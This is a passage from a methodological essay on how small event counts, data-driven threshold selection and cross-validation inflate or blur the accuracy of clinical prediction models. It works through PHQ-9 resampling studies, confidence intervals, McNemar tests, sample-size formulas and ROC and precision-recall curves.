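Most of the early work used simulated scores. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, used real ones. The PHQ-9 has nine questions and a score from 0 to 27, and doctors usually treat 10 or more as a positive result. The team combined data from 100 studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression, and treated them as a complete population. In this population the Youden index was highest at a cutoff of 8, with a sensitivity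 of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. (Levis and colleagues don't recommend 8 for clinical use, because they had pooled studies that diagnosed depression in different ways.)

They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes, as if each sample were a separate study. In every sample, they found the cutoff with the highest Youden index and compared the accuracy at that cutoff with the population's accuracy at a cutoff of 8. They also measured the accuracy of a fixed cutoff of 8 in each sample. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

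| Participants | Cases expected | Sensitivity, chosen cutoff | Specificity, chosen cutoff | Sensitivity, fixed cutoff | Specificity, fixed cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| 200 | 20 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 500 | 51 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 102 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

With 100 participants, the chosen cutoff ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of the samples gave the correct value of 8. With 1,000 participants, it still ranged from 5 to 11, and 33% gave 8. Accuracy estimates at the fixed cutoff had almost no bias at any sample size, so the errors came from choosing the cutoff and not from small samples alone.

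The table slightly understates the problem because it compares the chosen cutoffs with the best cutoff in the population, and most of the chosen cutoffs would have a lower Youden index than the best one on new patients. An error of 6 points is smaller than the random error in a single study with ten cases, but it doesn't cancel out when a reviewer pools many studies, as random errors tend to.

An earlier study, *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools* (2021), found similar results for another questionnaire, the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, using data from 13,255 women. The chosen cutoff ranged from 5 to 17 in samples of 100 and from 8 to 13 in samples of 1,000. Sensitivity was overestimated by an average of about 7 percentage points in the smaller samples and about 1 point in the larger ones.

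Real studies of depression questionnaires are often small enough for this to matter. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies with a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases. In 76% of them the "optimal" cutoff differed from the standard one, and in 40% of those the researchers recommended their own cutoff for their population. The resampling produced the same kind of disagreement from a single population, yet researchers often conclude from such disagreement that different groups of patients need different cutoffs.

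### Why sensitivity suffers more than specificity

In a sample of 100 people with ten cases, each case counts for 10 percentage points of sensitivity, while each of the 90 non-cases counts for just over 1 point of specificity. Most of the chance variation in the Youden index comes from the cases, so a search for the highest index mostly finds thresholds where sensitivity is high by luck.

The distribution of the scores adds to this. Non-cases had a median PHQ-9 score of 3 and clustered at the low end, while the cases' scores spread widely around 13, so a slightly lower cutoff can pick up an extra case or two with little loss of specificity.

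Specificity errors nearly cancelled out across the 1,000 samples, but specificity can be badly wrong in a single study. When the chosen cutoff was 5 or lower, specificity was 16 to 17 points below the population value, and when the cutoff was 11 or higher, it was 9 to 11 points above. Sensitivity showed the opposite pattern but shifted upward, so it was too high on average even in samples that gave the correct cutoff of 8.

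### Selective reporting of cutoffs

Many studies report accuracy only at the cutoffs that worked well in their own data. Levis and colleagues call this selective cutoff reporting, and it can distort a meta-analysis even if every published figure is correct.

Suppose the cases in one small study happen to have unusually high PHQ-9 scores. The best cutoff may then be 13, and the researchers publish the sensitivity at 13, which is higher than usual for that cutoff. In another study the cases happen to have low scores, so the best cutoff is 7, and the published sensitivity at 7 is lower than usual. A reviewer who collects the published results for each cutoff will therefore overestimate sensitivity at high cutoffs and underestimate it at low ones, which makes sensitivity seem to depend less on the cutoff than it does. Earlier research on the PHQ-9 that Levis and colleagues cite found this pattern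 on either side of the standard cutoff.

If every study reported its results at every cutoff, a reviewer could pool all the results for a cutoff of 10, including the poor ones. The original researchers would only need to publish a longer table.

### Where machine-learning studies choose the threshold

Machine-learning teams usually keep some patients out of the training data, but this doesn't prevent optimism if they also use those patients to choose the threshold. There are three common arrangements:

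- **The test set.** The team chooses the threshold on the same patients it uses to report accuracy. The model may never have seen these patients, but the threshold depends on their outcomes, so the accuracy is too high on average. When da Costa and colleagues set their thresholds this way to reach 94% sensitivity, that sensitivity was a choice and not a finding.
- **A separate validation set.** The team chooses the threshold on one group and applies it unchanged to another, as Murphy and colleagues did with the Dutch hospital notes. The test results are then fair for that threshold, but a small validation set may still produce a poor one.
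- **Nested cross-validation.** The team divides the patients into several parts, or folds, and uses each in turn as the test set. For each test fold it trains the model and chooses the threshold using only the other folds. Every patient is eventually a test patient, and no patient's outcome affects the threshold applied to them.

Nested cross-validation measures how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of threshold. It doesn't measure how well one particular threshold works, so the team still has to choose one for the hospital, usually by applying the procedure to all the patients.

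It also leaves few cases in each subset. With three test folds and a quarter of the remaining patients set aside to choose the threshold, the invented cohort would have about eight cases in each test fold and only four for each threshold choice.

### Threshold tuning in 45 datasets

Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, measured how much tuning the threshold helps compared with using the default of 0.5. The study covered 45 classification tasks and four kinds of model: logistic regression, random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks. For each model, Musayev chose the threshold with the highest F1 on the validation patients or items, then compared its F1 with the default's on the test fold.

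| Cases to non-cases | Average change in F1 from tuning |
|---|---|
| More than 1:5 | −0.009 |
| 1:5 to 1:15 | +0.045 |
| 1:15 to 1:40 | +0.120 |
| 1:40 to 1:100 | +0.100 |
| Less than 1:100 | +0.045 |

The invented cohort, at 1:19, would be in the group with the largest gain. Musayev suggests the gain shrinks beyond 1:100 because the validation data contain too few cases for a stable threshold, but did not test this directly.

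The gain from choosing a threshold could also rise and then fall as events become rarer because of F1 itself, even if teams always found the best threshold. When events are common, the default threshold may already be close to the best one. When they are very rare, the gain is small because it cannot exceed the model's best F1. A calibrated model's best F1 is twice its best threshold, so for a model as good as A, the best F1 falls from 0.34 at a prevalence of 10% to 0.09 at 1% and 0.02 at 0.1%.

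Musayev also tested whether poorly calibrated models gain more from tuning the threshold. If they did, researchers could check calibration first and tune only when necessary. But the correlation between calibration error and the gain in F1 was −0.087, too weak to be useful. This is not very surprising, because even a perfectly calibrated model such as A can reach its highest F1 at a threshold far below 0.5.

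The F1 threshold rule also fits a result that Musayev treats as an anomaly. Random forests gained the most from tuning across the 45 tasks (+0.101), but a random forest gained nothing on a dataset of 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. Its F1 there was 0.86, so the best threshold under the rule is half that, 0.43, and the tuned thresholds averaged 0.42. Both are close to the default of 0.5, so tuning made hardly any difference.

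The evidence has limits for clinical use. Musayev is the study's only author, and 30 of the tasks are synthetic. The other 15 use real data from three sources, on handwritten digits, wine and breast cancer. The gains also varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of 0.131 in the group with the highest average gain.

Musayev recommends always tuning the threshold on validation data because it requires few resources. Tuning does take little computing time, but in a small clinical dataset the cases set aside for it could have helped to train or test the model.

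### Remedies and their costs

The most reliable remedy is to fix the threshold before looking at the outcomes. In the PHQ-9 study, this kept the average error in both sensitivity and specificity below 1 percentage point, even with ten cases. This approach doesn't use any events to choose the threshold, but the threshold needs a clinical justification, and a new model has to be well calibrated.

Readers may also find it hard to tell whether a team set its threshold in advance. In *A tailored fit that doesn't fit all*, a review of the literature on thresholds in diagnostic studies, Arredondo Montero (2025) reports that reviewers often misuse QUADAS-2, a standard tool for judging the risk of bias, by treating any stated threshold as one set in advance. Studies that chose and tested a threshold on the same patients can then be rated as having a low risk of bias.

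When no clinical threshold exists, the main alternative is to choose one inside cross-validation. Nikolaidis, Sachpekidis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography*, using heart ultrasound videos from 90 patients, 48 of whom had an aortic valve with two leaflets instead of the usual three. The team divided the patients into three test folds of about 30. For each fold, it used the other 60 patients to train and calibrate a combination of models, tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, and kept the one with the highest F1. It then applied that threshold once to the test fold, and repeated the whole process with ten random starting points for training.

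The chosen threshold averaged 0.19, 0.33 and 0.43 in the three folds. Within a fold, its standard deviation across the ten runs was between 0.13 and 0.27, even though the patients were the same each time. Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge this instability and propose testing clinically fixed thresholds in larger groups. Their average F1 of 0.907 varied by only 0.003 between runs, but this variation reflects the randomness of training and doesn't measure how F1 would vary with other patients.

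Their results also show a complication of using a different threshold in each fold. The reported precision and recall imply a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity above 0.9. A concave ROC curve through this point would have an area of about 0.9 or more, but the area for all patients together was 0.849. This may be because the pooled curve mixes scores from three separately trained models, while the sensitivity and specificity come from three separate thresholds, so no single threshold on the curve has to match them.

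Choosing thresholds was also fairly easy here, because more than half of the patients had the condition, which left about 32 cases for setting each threshold. If 5% of the patients had been affected, there would have been three cases for each.

Bootstrap correction lets a team use all its patients for both tasks and then estimate the optimism. The team draws a new sample of the same size from its patients, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. It chooses the best threshold in the new sample and calculates the Youden index at that threshold in both the new sample and the original data. The difference is one estimate of the optimism. The team repeats this several hundred times and subtracts the average difference from the index it first observed. If it trained the model on the same patients, it also has to retrain it on each new sample.

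Bootstrapping uses every event but adds no information. Each bootstrap sample from the invented cohort would contain only about 16 of the 25 cases, some more than once, so the correction is itself uncertain. Bootstrapping also doesn't make the chosen threshold more stable. Levis and colleagues suggest it for studies of depression questionnaires but say that it needs more testing there.

Smoothing the ROC curve makes the threshold more stable. An observed ROC curve rises in steps, and the highest Youden index usually lies on a step that is high by chance. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* (Ghosal, 2025) describes several ways of fitting a smooth curve, such as assuming that the scores of cases and non-cases each follow a bell curve. This assumption is correct for model A. If a team also knew that the two bell curves were equally wide, it could put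 the threshold halfway between the two average scores. In 95% of cohorts like the invented one, that threshold would be between about 4% and 6%, compared with 2% to 10% for the usual search.

Assuming the wrong distribution can bias the threshold, as Leeflang and colleagues found in their simulations, but the bias may be small. For example, the PHQ-9 scores of people without depression are far from a bell curve. Modeling the scores of people with and without depression as two bell curves, using the published means and standard deviations, would still give a cutoff of about 8 or 9, much closer to the correct value of 8 than many of the cutoffs chosen from samples of 100 people.

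Ghosal also lists alternatives to the Youden index, including the point on the ROC curve closest to the top-left corner, the highest product of sensitivity and specificity, and the "index of union", which is based on how close sensitivity and specificity both are to the AUROC. For model A, these all have the same true optimum, a threshold of 5%, but they can give different thresholds in a small sample. Trying them all and reporting the most flattering result adds another source of optimism. A bootstrap corrects for this only if it also repeats the choice among criteria.

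Whatever method a team uses, it can report how much the chosen threshold varies across folds or bootstrap samples. Thiele and Hirschfeld, in *Confidence intervals and sample size planning for optimal cutpoints*, note that many researchers don't report this precision and use samples too small to estimate a threshold well. A doctor who reads that the best threshold for model A is "5%, with a plausible range from 2% to 10%" knows that the data are compatible with several thresholds and can choose among them on clinical grounds. Reporting the range doesn't make the accuracy estimates any less optimistic, however.

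## How few events make sensitivity uncertain

Fixing the threshold in advance avoids the optimism that comes from choosing it on the test patients, but the results still depend on chance. Sensitivity in the invented cohort rests on 25 cases, each worth 4 percentage points, however many non-cases there are. If a team tested model A on many such cohorts, at a threshold where its true sensitivity is 0.57, it would find between 10 and 19 of the 25 cases in about 95% of the cohorts. The measured sensitivity in those cohorts would range from 0.40 to 0.76, even though the model, the threshold and the kind of patients stayed the same.

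### Intervals for sensitivity and specificity

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true values that are compatible with the result. For small samples, a good choice is the Wilson interval. If the true sensitivity is s and there are n cases, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is √(s(1 − s)/n). The Wilson interval contains every value of s that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed sensitivity p. Solving for s gives the two ends of the interval:

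(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If model A finds 14 of the 25 cases, the interval for its sensitivity is 0.55 ± 0.18. The table uses the results expected from A and B at thresholds of 0.067 and 0.044, assuming the team set both thresholds before seeing any outcomes.

| | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of A | 14 of 25 | 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.73 |
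| Sensitivity of B | 18 of 25 | 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.86 |
| Specificity of A | 377 of 475 | 0.79 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Specificity of B | 181 of 475 | 0.38 | 0.34 to 0.43 |

The data give each specificity to within about 4 percentage points, but each sensitivity only to within 17 or 18. A reader can be sure that B raises more false alarms than A, but not that it detects more cases.

Many papers use the Wald interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which is simpler but works badly when there are few cases or when p is close to 0 or 1. In the heart-failure study from Ho Chi Minh City, the point score predicted 12 of 13 deaths. The Wald interval for its sensitivity would run from 0.78 to 1.07, above the maximum possible value of 1, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.67 to 0.99. The random forest predicted 11 of the deaths, and its Wilson interval runs from 0.58 to 0.96.

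### Comparing two models on the same patients

When two models score the same patients, only the cases that one model finds and the other misses help show which is more sensitive. McNemar's test therefore uses only these cases. If the models are equally sensitive, each of these cases is equally likely to favour either one. The exact version of the test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

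Suppose A finds five cases that B misses, and B finds none that A misses. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either model, all five would favour the same one with a probability of 2/32. The p-value is therefore 0.0625, just above the usual limit of 0.05. With six such cases instead of five, it is 2/64, or 0.031. With 25 events, a significant result in the exact test therefore needs a difference of at least six cases, or 24 percentage points, and a larger one if each model finds cases that the other misses.

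| Cases found only by A | Cases found only by B | Difference in sensitivity (points) | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0 | 24 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 7 | 1 | 24 | 0.070 | 0.039 |
| 8 | 1 | 28 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 2 | 32 | 0.039 | 0.022 |

The last column shows the mid-p test, a less strict version that subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend it over the exact test. They calculated how often each version gives a false positive in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. With 10 to 30 pairs, the exact test's false positive rate averaged only 0.9%, well below the 5% limit, so it misses real differences unnecessarily. The mid-p test averaged 2.1% and did not exceed 5% in any scenario. It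 lowers the smallest significant difference in the invented cohort from 24 points to 20, which is still large.

In the exact test, a difference of one case always gives a p-value of 1, whether the disagreements split 1 to 0 or 5 to 4, so it is no evidence that one model is more sensitive. This applies to the 12 and 11 deaths in the heart-failure study, and to the four and three events that logistic regression and XGBoost detected in the Alzheimer's study.

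The same test works for specificity when it is applied to the non-cases on which the models disagree. A difference in sensitivity is easiest to interpret when the models' specificities are about equal.

### Why overlapping intervals can mislead

Readers often conclude that there is no real difference between two estimates if their confidence intervals overlap. This rule is too strict even for two separate groups of patients. If both estimates have the same standard error, the intervals overlap until the estimates are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a gap of 2.8 is enough for statistical significance.

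A bigger problem with paired data is that the intervals don't show how often the models agree. At a specificity of 0.79, A should find about 14 of the 25 cases and B about 8, and their intervals, 0.37 to 0.73 and 0.17 to 0.52, overlap. If A found all 8 of B's cases and 6 more, the cases found by only one model split 6 to 0, and the exact p-value is 0.031. If A found only 4 of B's cases, the split is 10 to 4 and the p-value is 0.18. The sensitivities and their intervals are the same in both situations, so readers can't run the test if a paper reports only these figures. They could if it also reported how many cases were found by A alone and how many by B alone.

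### Why a non-significant difference doesn't mean the models are equal

With the 10 to 4 split, an approximate 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity runs from 4 percentage points in B's favour to 52 in A's. The result is compatible with equal sensitivity, but also with A finding twice as many cases as B.

A is much better at this specificity, with a true sensitivity of 0.57 compared with 0.30 for B. If the two models' errors on the cases are unrelated, the exact test would detect this difference in only about 36% of cohorts with 25 events. Most teams running this study would therefore report no significant difference between A, which is useful, and B, which is nearly useless.

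Fagerland and colleagues calculated that, for an 80% chance of a significant result, the mid-p test needed on average 24 pairs if the true difference was 35 percentage points, 43 if it was 25 points and 104 if it was 15 points. They warn against using these averages to plan a study, because the numbers vary greatly between scenarios. Still, the averages suggest that a comparison with 25 events can reliably detect only very large differences in sensitivity.

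### Cross-validation with two or three cases per fold

If a team uses ten-fold cross-validation on the invented cohort and spreads the cases evenly, each fold has two or three cases. In a fold with two cases, sensitivity can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If the team instead divides the patients purely at random, about half of all divisions leave at least one fold with no cases, where sensitivity is undefined.

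If A's true sensitivity is 0.57, the standard deviation of sensitivity across the folds is about 0.31. A paper might report this as "0.57 ± 0.31", but 0.31 measures how much sensitivity varies between single folds of 50 patients, not how uncertain the average is. Dividing 0.31 by the square root of the number of folds gives 0.10, which would be a reasonable standard error if a finished model had been tested on ten separate groups.

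In cross-validation, however, the team trains a new model for each fold, and any two of the ten training sets share eight ninths of their patients. One unusual patient can affect nine of the models and the test result of the tenth. The fold results are therefore not independent, and the usual formula tends to underestimate the standard error. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, cite a proof that a single round of cross-validation cannot provide an unbiased estimate of its own standard error.

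They also simulated a study with 90 observations and 1,000 predictors. Intervals that should have missed the true error rate 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time. These intervals were calculated from the errors for individual observations, not from the spread across folds, so pooling the patients from all folds and counting the errors doesn't fully solve the problem either. Few clinical datasets have so many predictors per patient, and the effect may be smaller with fewer predictors.

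*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) reports error bars of about ±10 percentage points for brain-imaging studies with 100 samples, and finds that the standard error across folds greatly understates them. The review *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease* found that about 40% of studies had fewer than 200 participants and that many of the reported differences between models are within the noise.

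*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) tested the usual 95% interval for the AUROC on a much larger collection of datasets, most of them not medical. The study computed the interval from five-fold cross-validation on half of each dataset. This interval contained the AUROC measured on the other half only 55% of the time. But that second AUROC is also uncertain, so even a perfect interval would contain it only about 83% of the time if both halves give equally precise estimates. The shortfall is therefore smaller than a comparison with 95% suggests.

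A common correction, from Nadeau and Bengio, widens the standard error to allow for the overlap between training sets. If a team compares two models on R splits, and the differences have an average of d and a standard deviation of s, the corrected test statistic is

t = d / √((1/R + test size/training size) × s²).

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 50 differences from repeated ten-fold cross-validation, with an average of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The correction reduces t from 4.4, which looks conclusive, to 1.7, with p about 0.09. More repetitions reduce 1/R, but the ratio of test size to training size stays at 1/9. The correction is only approximate, and in Roth's comparison it raised coverage to 76%.

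Repeating cross-validation with new random splits is still useful. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, found that averaging 20 splits could reduce the noise as much as making the test set 11 times larger, which is more than the usual approximation predicts. However, part of the variance in their formula remains no matter how many splits are used, because every split draws on the same patients. A hundred repetitions on the invented cohort would produce a very stable average, but it would still be based on the same 25 cases.

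Researchers disagree about whether comparing two models is easier than measuring the performance of one. Bates and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that it is, in some sense, and it seems plausible that errors shared by both models would cancel out. But *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) describes one way a common method for judging differences between models can fail, and warns against reading too much into small differences.

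### Reporting the best of many models

A team that tests ten models on the same patients and reports the best one will usually overstate that model's performance, even if the team fixed every threshold in advance. Suppose all ten have a true sensitivity of 0.57 at the same specificity. If their errors are unrelated, the best will find about 18 of the 25 cases on average, an apparent sensitivity of 0.72. In practice, models tend to find the same easy cases and miss the same difficult ones, which reduces the bias. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the best would still find about 17 cases.

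Roth measured a similar effect on AUROC by comparing whichever of several models scored best on the test data with one picked at random. With ten models, the best one's AUROC was 0.040 higher on average. The gap was larger in small samples.

| Observations | Average gain in AUROC from picking the best model on test data |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.115 |
| 100 | 0.083 |
| 200 | 0.068 |
| 500 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 |

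Some of this gain is real rather than bias, because some of the models were better than others. This probably explains why the gain remained at 10,000 observations, where there is little noise. To isolate the effect of luck, Roth also trained the same random forest with different random seeds, the numbers that start its random choices. Reporting the best of ten seeds instead of the average raised the AUROC by 0.016, and the best of 100 raised it by 0.026.

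The remedy, as with thresholds, is to choose the model without the patients used to calculate the final result, for example inside the training folds of nested cross-validation. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* tested this on random data, in which no model can do better than chance. Ordinary cross-validation made the models look better than chance, especially in small samples, while nested cross-validation and a separate test set did not. These methods remove the bias, but a sensitivity based on 25 cases remains imprecise.

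### AUROC and calibration are uncertain too

Having few cases also makes the AUROC uncertain. The AUROC compares each case with each non-case, but the 11,875 pairs in the invented cohort all involve the same 25 cases. A standard formula gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.86 for model A, whose true AUROC is 0.76, and 0.47 to 0.69 for model B, whose true AUROC is 0.58. Model B's interval includes 0.5, so the data could not rule out that it is no better than chance.

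Assessing calibration usually requires even more events. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 studies of a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with Covid-19. Each study had 100 patients and about 43 events. Although the model was perfectly calibrated, the observed risk among patients with a predicted risk of 5% or less ranged from about 0% to 30% across the studies. At a predicted risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%.

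### How many events a study needs

The older advice to have at least 100 to 200 events comes partly from *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* by Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), who tested six published models on samples of different sizes from a large dataset. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites Steyerberg's similar suggestion of at least 100 events and 100 non-events, and preferably more than 250 of each to detect small but important differences.

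Riley and colleagues consider these rules a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and on how widely its predicted risks vary. They recommend choosing the width of the confidence interval for each measure, then calculating how many patients that requires. For the Covid-19 model, where 43% of patients had the event, they calculated the following numbers of patients.

| Measure | Target width of the 95% interval | Patients | Events |
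|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Net benefit at a 30% threshold (as a share of its maximum) | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |

A study should meet the largest of these requirements, so the team would need 949 patients. Under the older rule of 100 events, the observed risk at a given predicted risk could vary by 20 to 25 percentage points from one study to another.

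Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, added formulas for sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and F1. They suggest an interval no wider than 0.1, and advise using these measures only when there is a good clinical reason for the threshold. For an expected sensitivity s and an interval of width w, their formula gives

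events = 4 × 1.96² × s(1 − s) / w².

For model A, with a sensitivity of 0.57, a confidence interval 0.1 wide requires 15.37 × 0.57 × 0.43 / 0.01, or 377 events. At a prevalence of 5%, that is about 7,500 patients, 15 times the size of the invented cohort. Doubling the acceptable width to 0.2 reduces the number of events needed to a quarter.

| Expected sensitivity | Events for a width of 0.1 | Events for a width of 0.2 |
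|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 377 | 95 |
| 0.80 | 246 | 62 |
| 0.90 | 139 | 35 |

The formula uses the Wald interval, so it becomes unreliable when the expected sensitivity is close to 1. For the Covid-19 model at a threshold of 10%, where the expected sensitivity is 0.988, it requires only 19 events. But even if the model detected all 19, the Wilson interval would run from 0.83 to 1. Whittle and colleagues acknowledge the limits of the Wald interval and report that the Agresti–Coull interval gave almost the same sample sizes. For 19 cases out of 19, however, their Agresti–Coull formula gives a lower limit of 0.79, so 19 events look too few by that method as well. The shortfall would not matter in a study that also met the far larger requirement for the calibration slope.

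These calculations all apply to measuring a single model. Comparing two models needs a separate calculation. *powerROC* (2025), which presents a tool that does this for discrimination, reports that most available software leaves it out. For sensitivity, the number of events needed depends on how often the models disagree about patients who have the event. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in sensitivity requires about 155 events if the models disagree on 20% of these patients, and about 233 if they disagree on 30%. At a prevalence of 5%, that means roughly 3,100 and 4,700 patients in total.

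### How often claims of superiority could be chance

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference, with 126 on classifying images and 221 on segmentation, or outlining structures such as organs and tumours. More than 80% of the papers claimed that their method outperformed others, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported this with a significance test.

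For each paper with enough information, the researchers then estimated the probability that the second-best method was really at least as good as the best one. They called this the probability of a false claim. It cannot exceed 50%, because the best method did better in the test.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the calculation | 43 | 131 |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% of papers | 53% of papers |
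| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% of papers | 25% of papers |

For classification, the calculation follows the same logic as McNemar's test. The median paper had 500 test images and a difference of 0.01 in accuracy, or five images. Suppose the two methods have accuracies of 0.80 and 0.79 and, as Christodoulou and colleagues assumed, are both right on 67% of the images. Then only the first method is right on 65 images, and only the second is right on 60. With that split, there is about a 33% probability that the second method is at least as good as the first. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that demonstrating an improvement of this size would take at least eight times as many images.

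A probability above 5% may still be quite low, so these results don't mean that 86% of the claims are false. Papers rarely report how often the methods agreed, so the researchers estimated it from five types of model on 12 imaging tasks. Their conclusions held when they assumed more or less agreement. But the calculation ignores the bias from reporting the best of many models, so the true probabilities may be higher.

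The study covers accuracy, which depends on every image in the test set. Sensitivity depends only on the cases, which in the heart-failure study are the 13 patients who died. If the point score and the random forest disagreed on only one of these deaths, the same method gives a 25% probability that the forest is at least as sensitive as the score. If they disagreed on three, the probability is 31%.

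## ROC and precision-recall curves as threshold-free comparisons

Sensitivity and specificity describe a model's performance at one threshold. ROC and precision-recall curves show performance at every threshold, so a team can compare two models without choosing a threshold. The area under either curve summarizes the curve as a single number, but researchers disagree about which area to trust when events are rare.

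### From a ranked list to two curves

To draw either curve, an analyst ranks the patients by predicted risk and lowers the threshold past one patient at a time. The table shows these steps for ten patients, three of whom have the event, from the earlier example of an unstable threshold.

| Threshold | Event | Cases found | False alarms | Sensitivity | 1 − specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
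| 0.70 | yes | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | no | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | yes | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 0.35 | no | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 0.28 | no | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 0.22 | no | 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | yes | 3 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 0.12 | no | 3 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 0.08 | no | 3 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | no | 3 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

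The ROC curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity. With three cases and seven non-cases, as the threshold is lowered, the curve moves up by a third at each case and right by a seventh at each non-case. The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, and it zigzags because precision rises at a case and falls at a non-case.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is also the share of pairs of one case and one non-case in which the case has the higher predicted risk. Three cases and seven non-cases make 21 pairs. The case with a risk of 0.70 ranks above all seven non-cases, the one with 0.45 above six, and the one with 0.20 above three, so the AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76. A pair with equal scores counts as half, as in the formal definition in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026). Counting ties this way matters for point scores, where many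 patients have the same total.

Analysts usually estimate the area under the precision-recall curve, the AUPRC, by the average precision. This is the sum of the precision at each case, multiplied by the rise in sensitivity there:

average precision = (1/3 × 1/1) + (1/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 3/7) = 0.70.

Some analysts join the points with straight lines instead, which gives an AUPRC of 0.65 for the same ten patients. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that straight lines are correct between points on a ROC curve but not on a precision-recall curve. Two papers can therefore report different AUPRCs for the same predictions.

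Average precision, like the AUROC, depends only on how the model ranks patients, so neither measure can be improved by the choice of threshold or used to detect miscalibration. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's predicted risks by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91, even though doctors following the model would then advise against advanced surgery for women who almost certainly had cancer.

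### One ROC curve at three prevalences

A model that ranks patients at random has an AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence, but its average precision equals the prevalence. More generally, if the event becomes rarer but the scores of cases and of non-cases each keep the same distribution, the ROC curve stays the same and the precision-recall curve drops.

*Model validation in machine learning* gives an example of a model with an AUROC of 0.934. At one threshold, the model has a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%. The tutorial applies the model to two groups, with prevalences of 50% and 5%. The last row below extends the calculation to a prevalence of 0.5%.

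| Prevalence | Cases | Non-cases | True positives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 68 | 4 | 94% |
| 5% | 100 | 1,900 | 68 | 76 | 47% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 19,900 | 68 | 796 | 8% |

The average precision falls from 0.918 in the first group to 0.463 in the second. Although the model and threshold are the same in every group, a doctor can nearly always trust an alarm in the first group but hardly ever in the third.

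Some researchers divide AUPRC by prevalence to remove the effect of prevalence, but the ratio still depends on it, as model A shows. *CODE-II* (2025), which presents a large collection of ECGs, uses this ratio to describe an AUPRC of 0.60 at a prevalence of 5% as 12 times better than random.

| Prevalence | AUROC of A | Average precision of A | Average precision ÷ prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
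| 5% | 0.76 | 0.17 | 3.5 |
| 0.5% | 0.76 | 0.022 | 4.4 |

At a prevalence of 50%, even a perfect model's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is only twice the prevalence. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) tried subtracting the prevalence from the AUPRC, dividing the AUPRC by the prevalence, and rescaling its range, but none of these made AUPRCs comparable between datasets. The effect of prevalence depends on the shape of each model's curve.

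This is less of a problem within one dataset. In the invented cohort, model B has an average precision of about 0.07, so the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves both rank A above B. The two areas can rank models differently on the same patients only if the ROC curves cross. Otherwise, the model with the higher ROC curve has fewer false alarms at any given sensitivity, and therefore higher precision.

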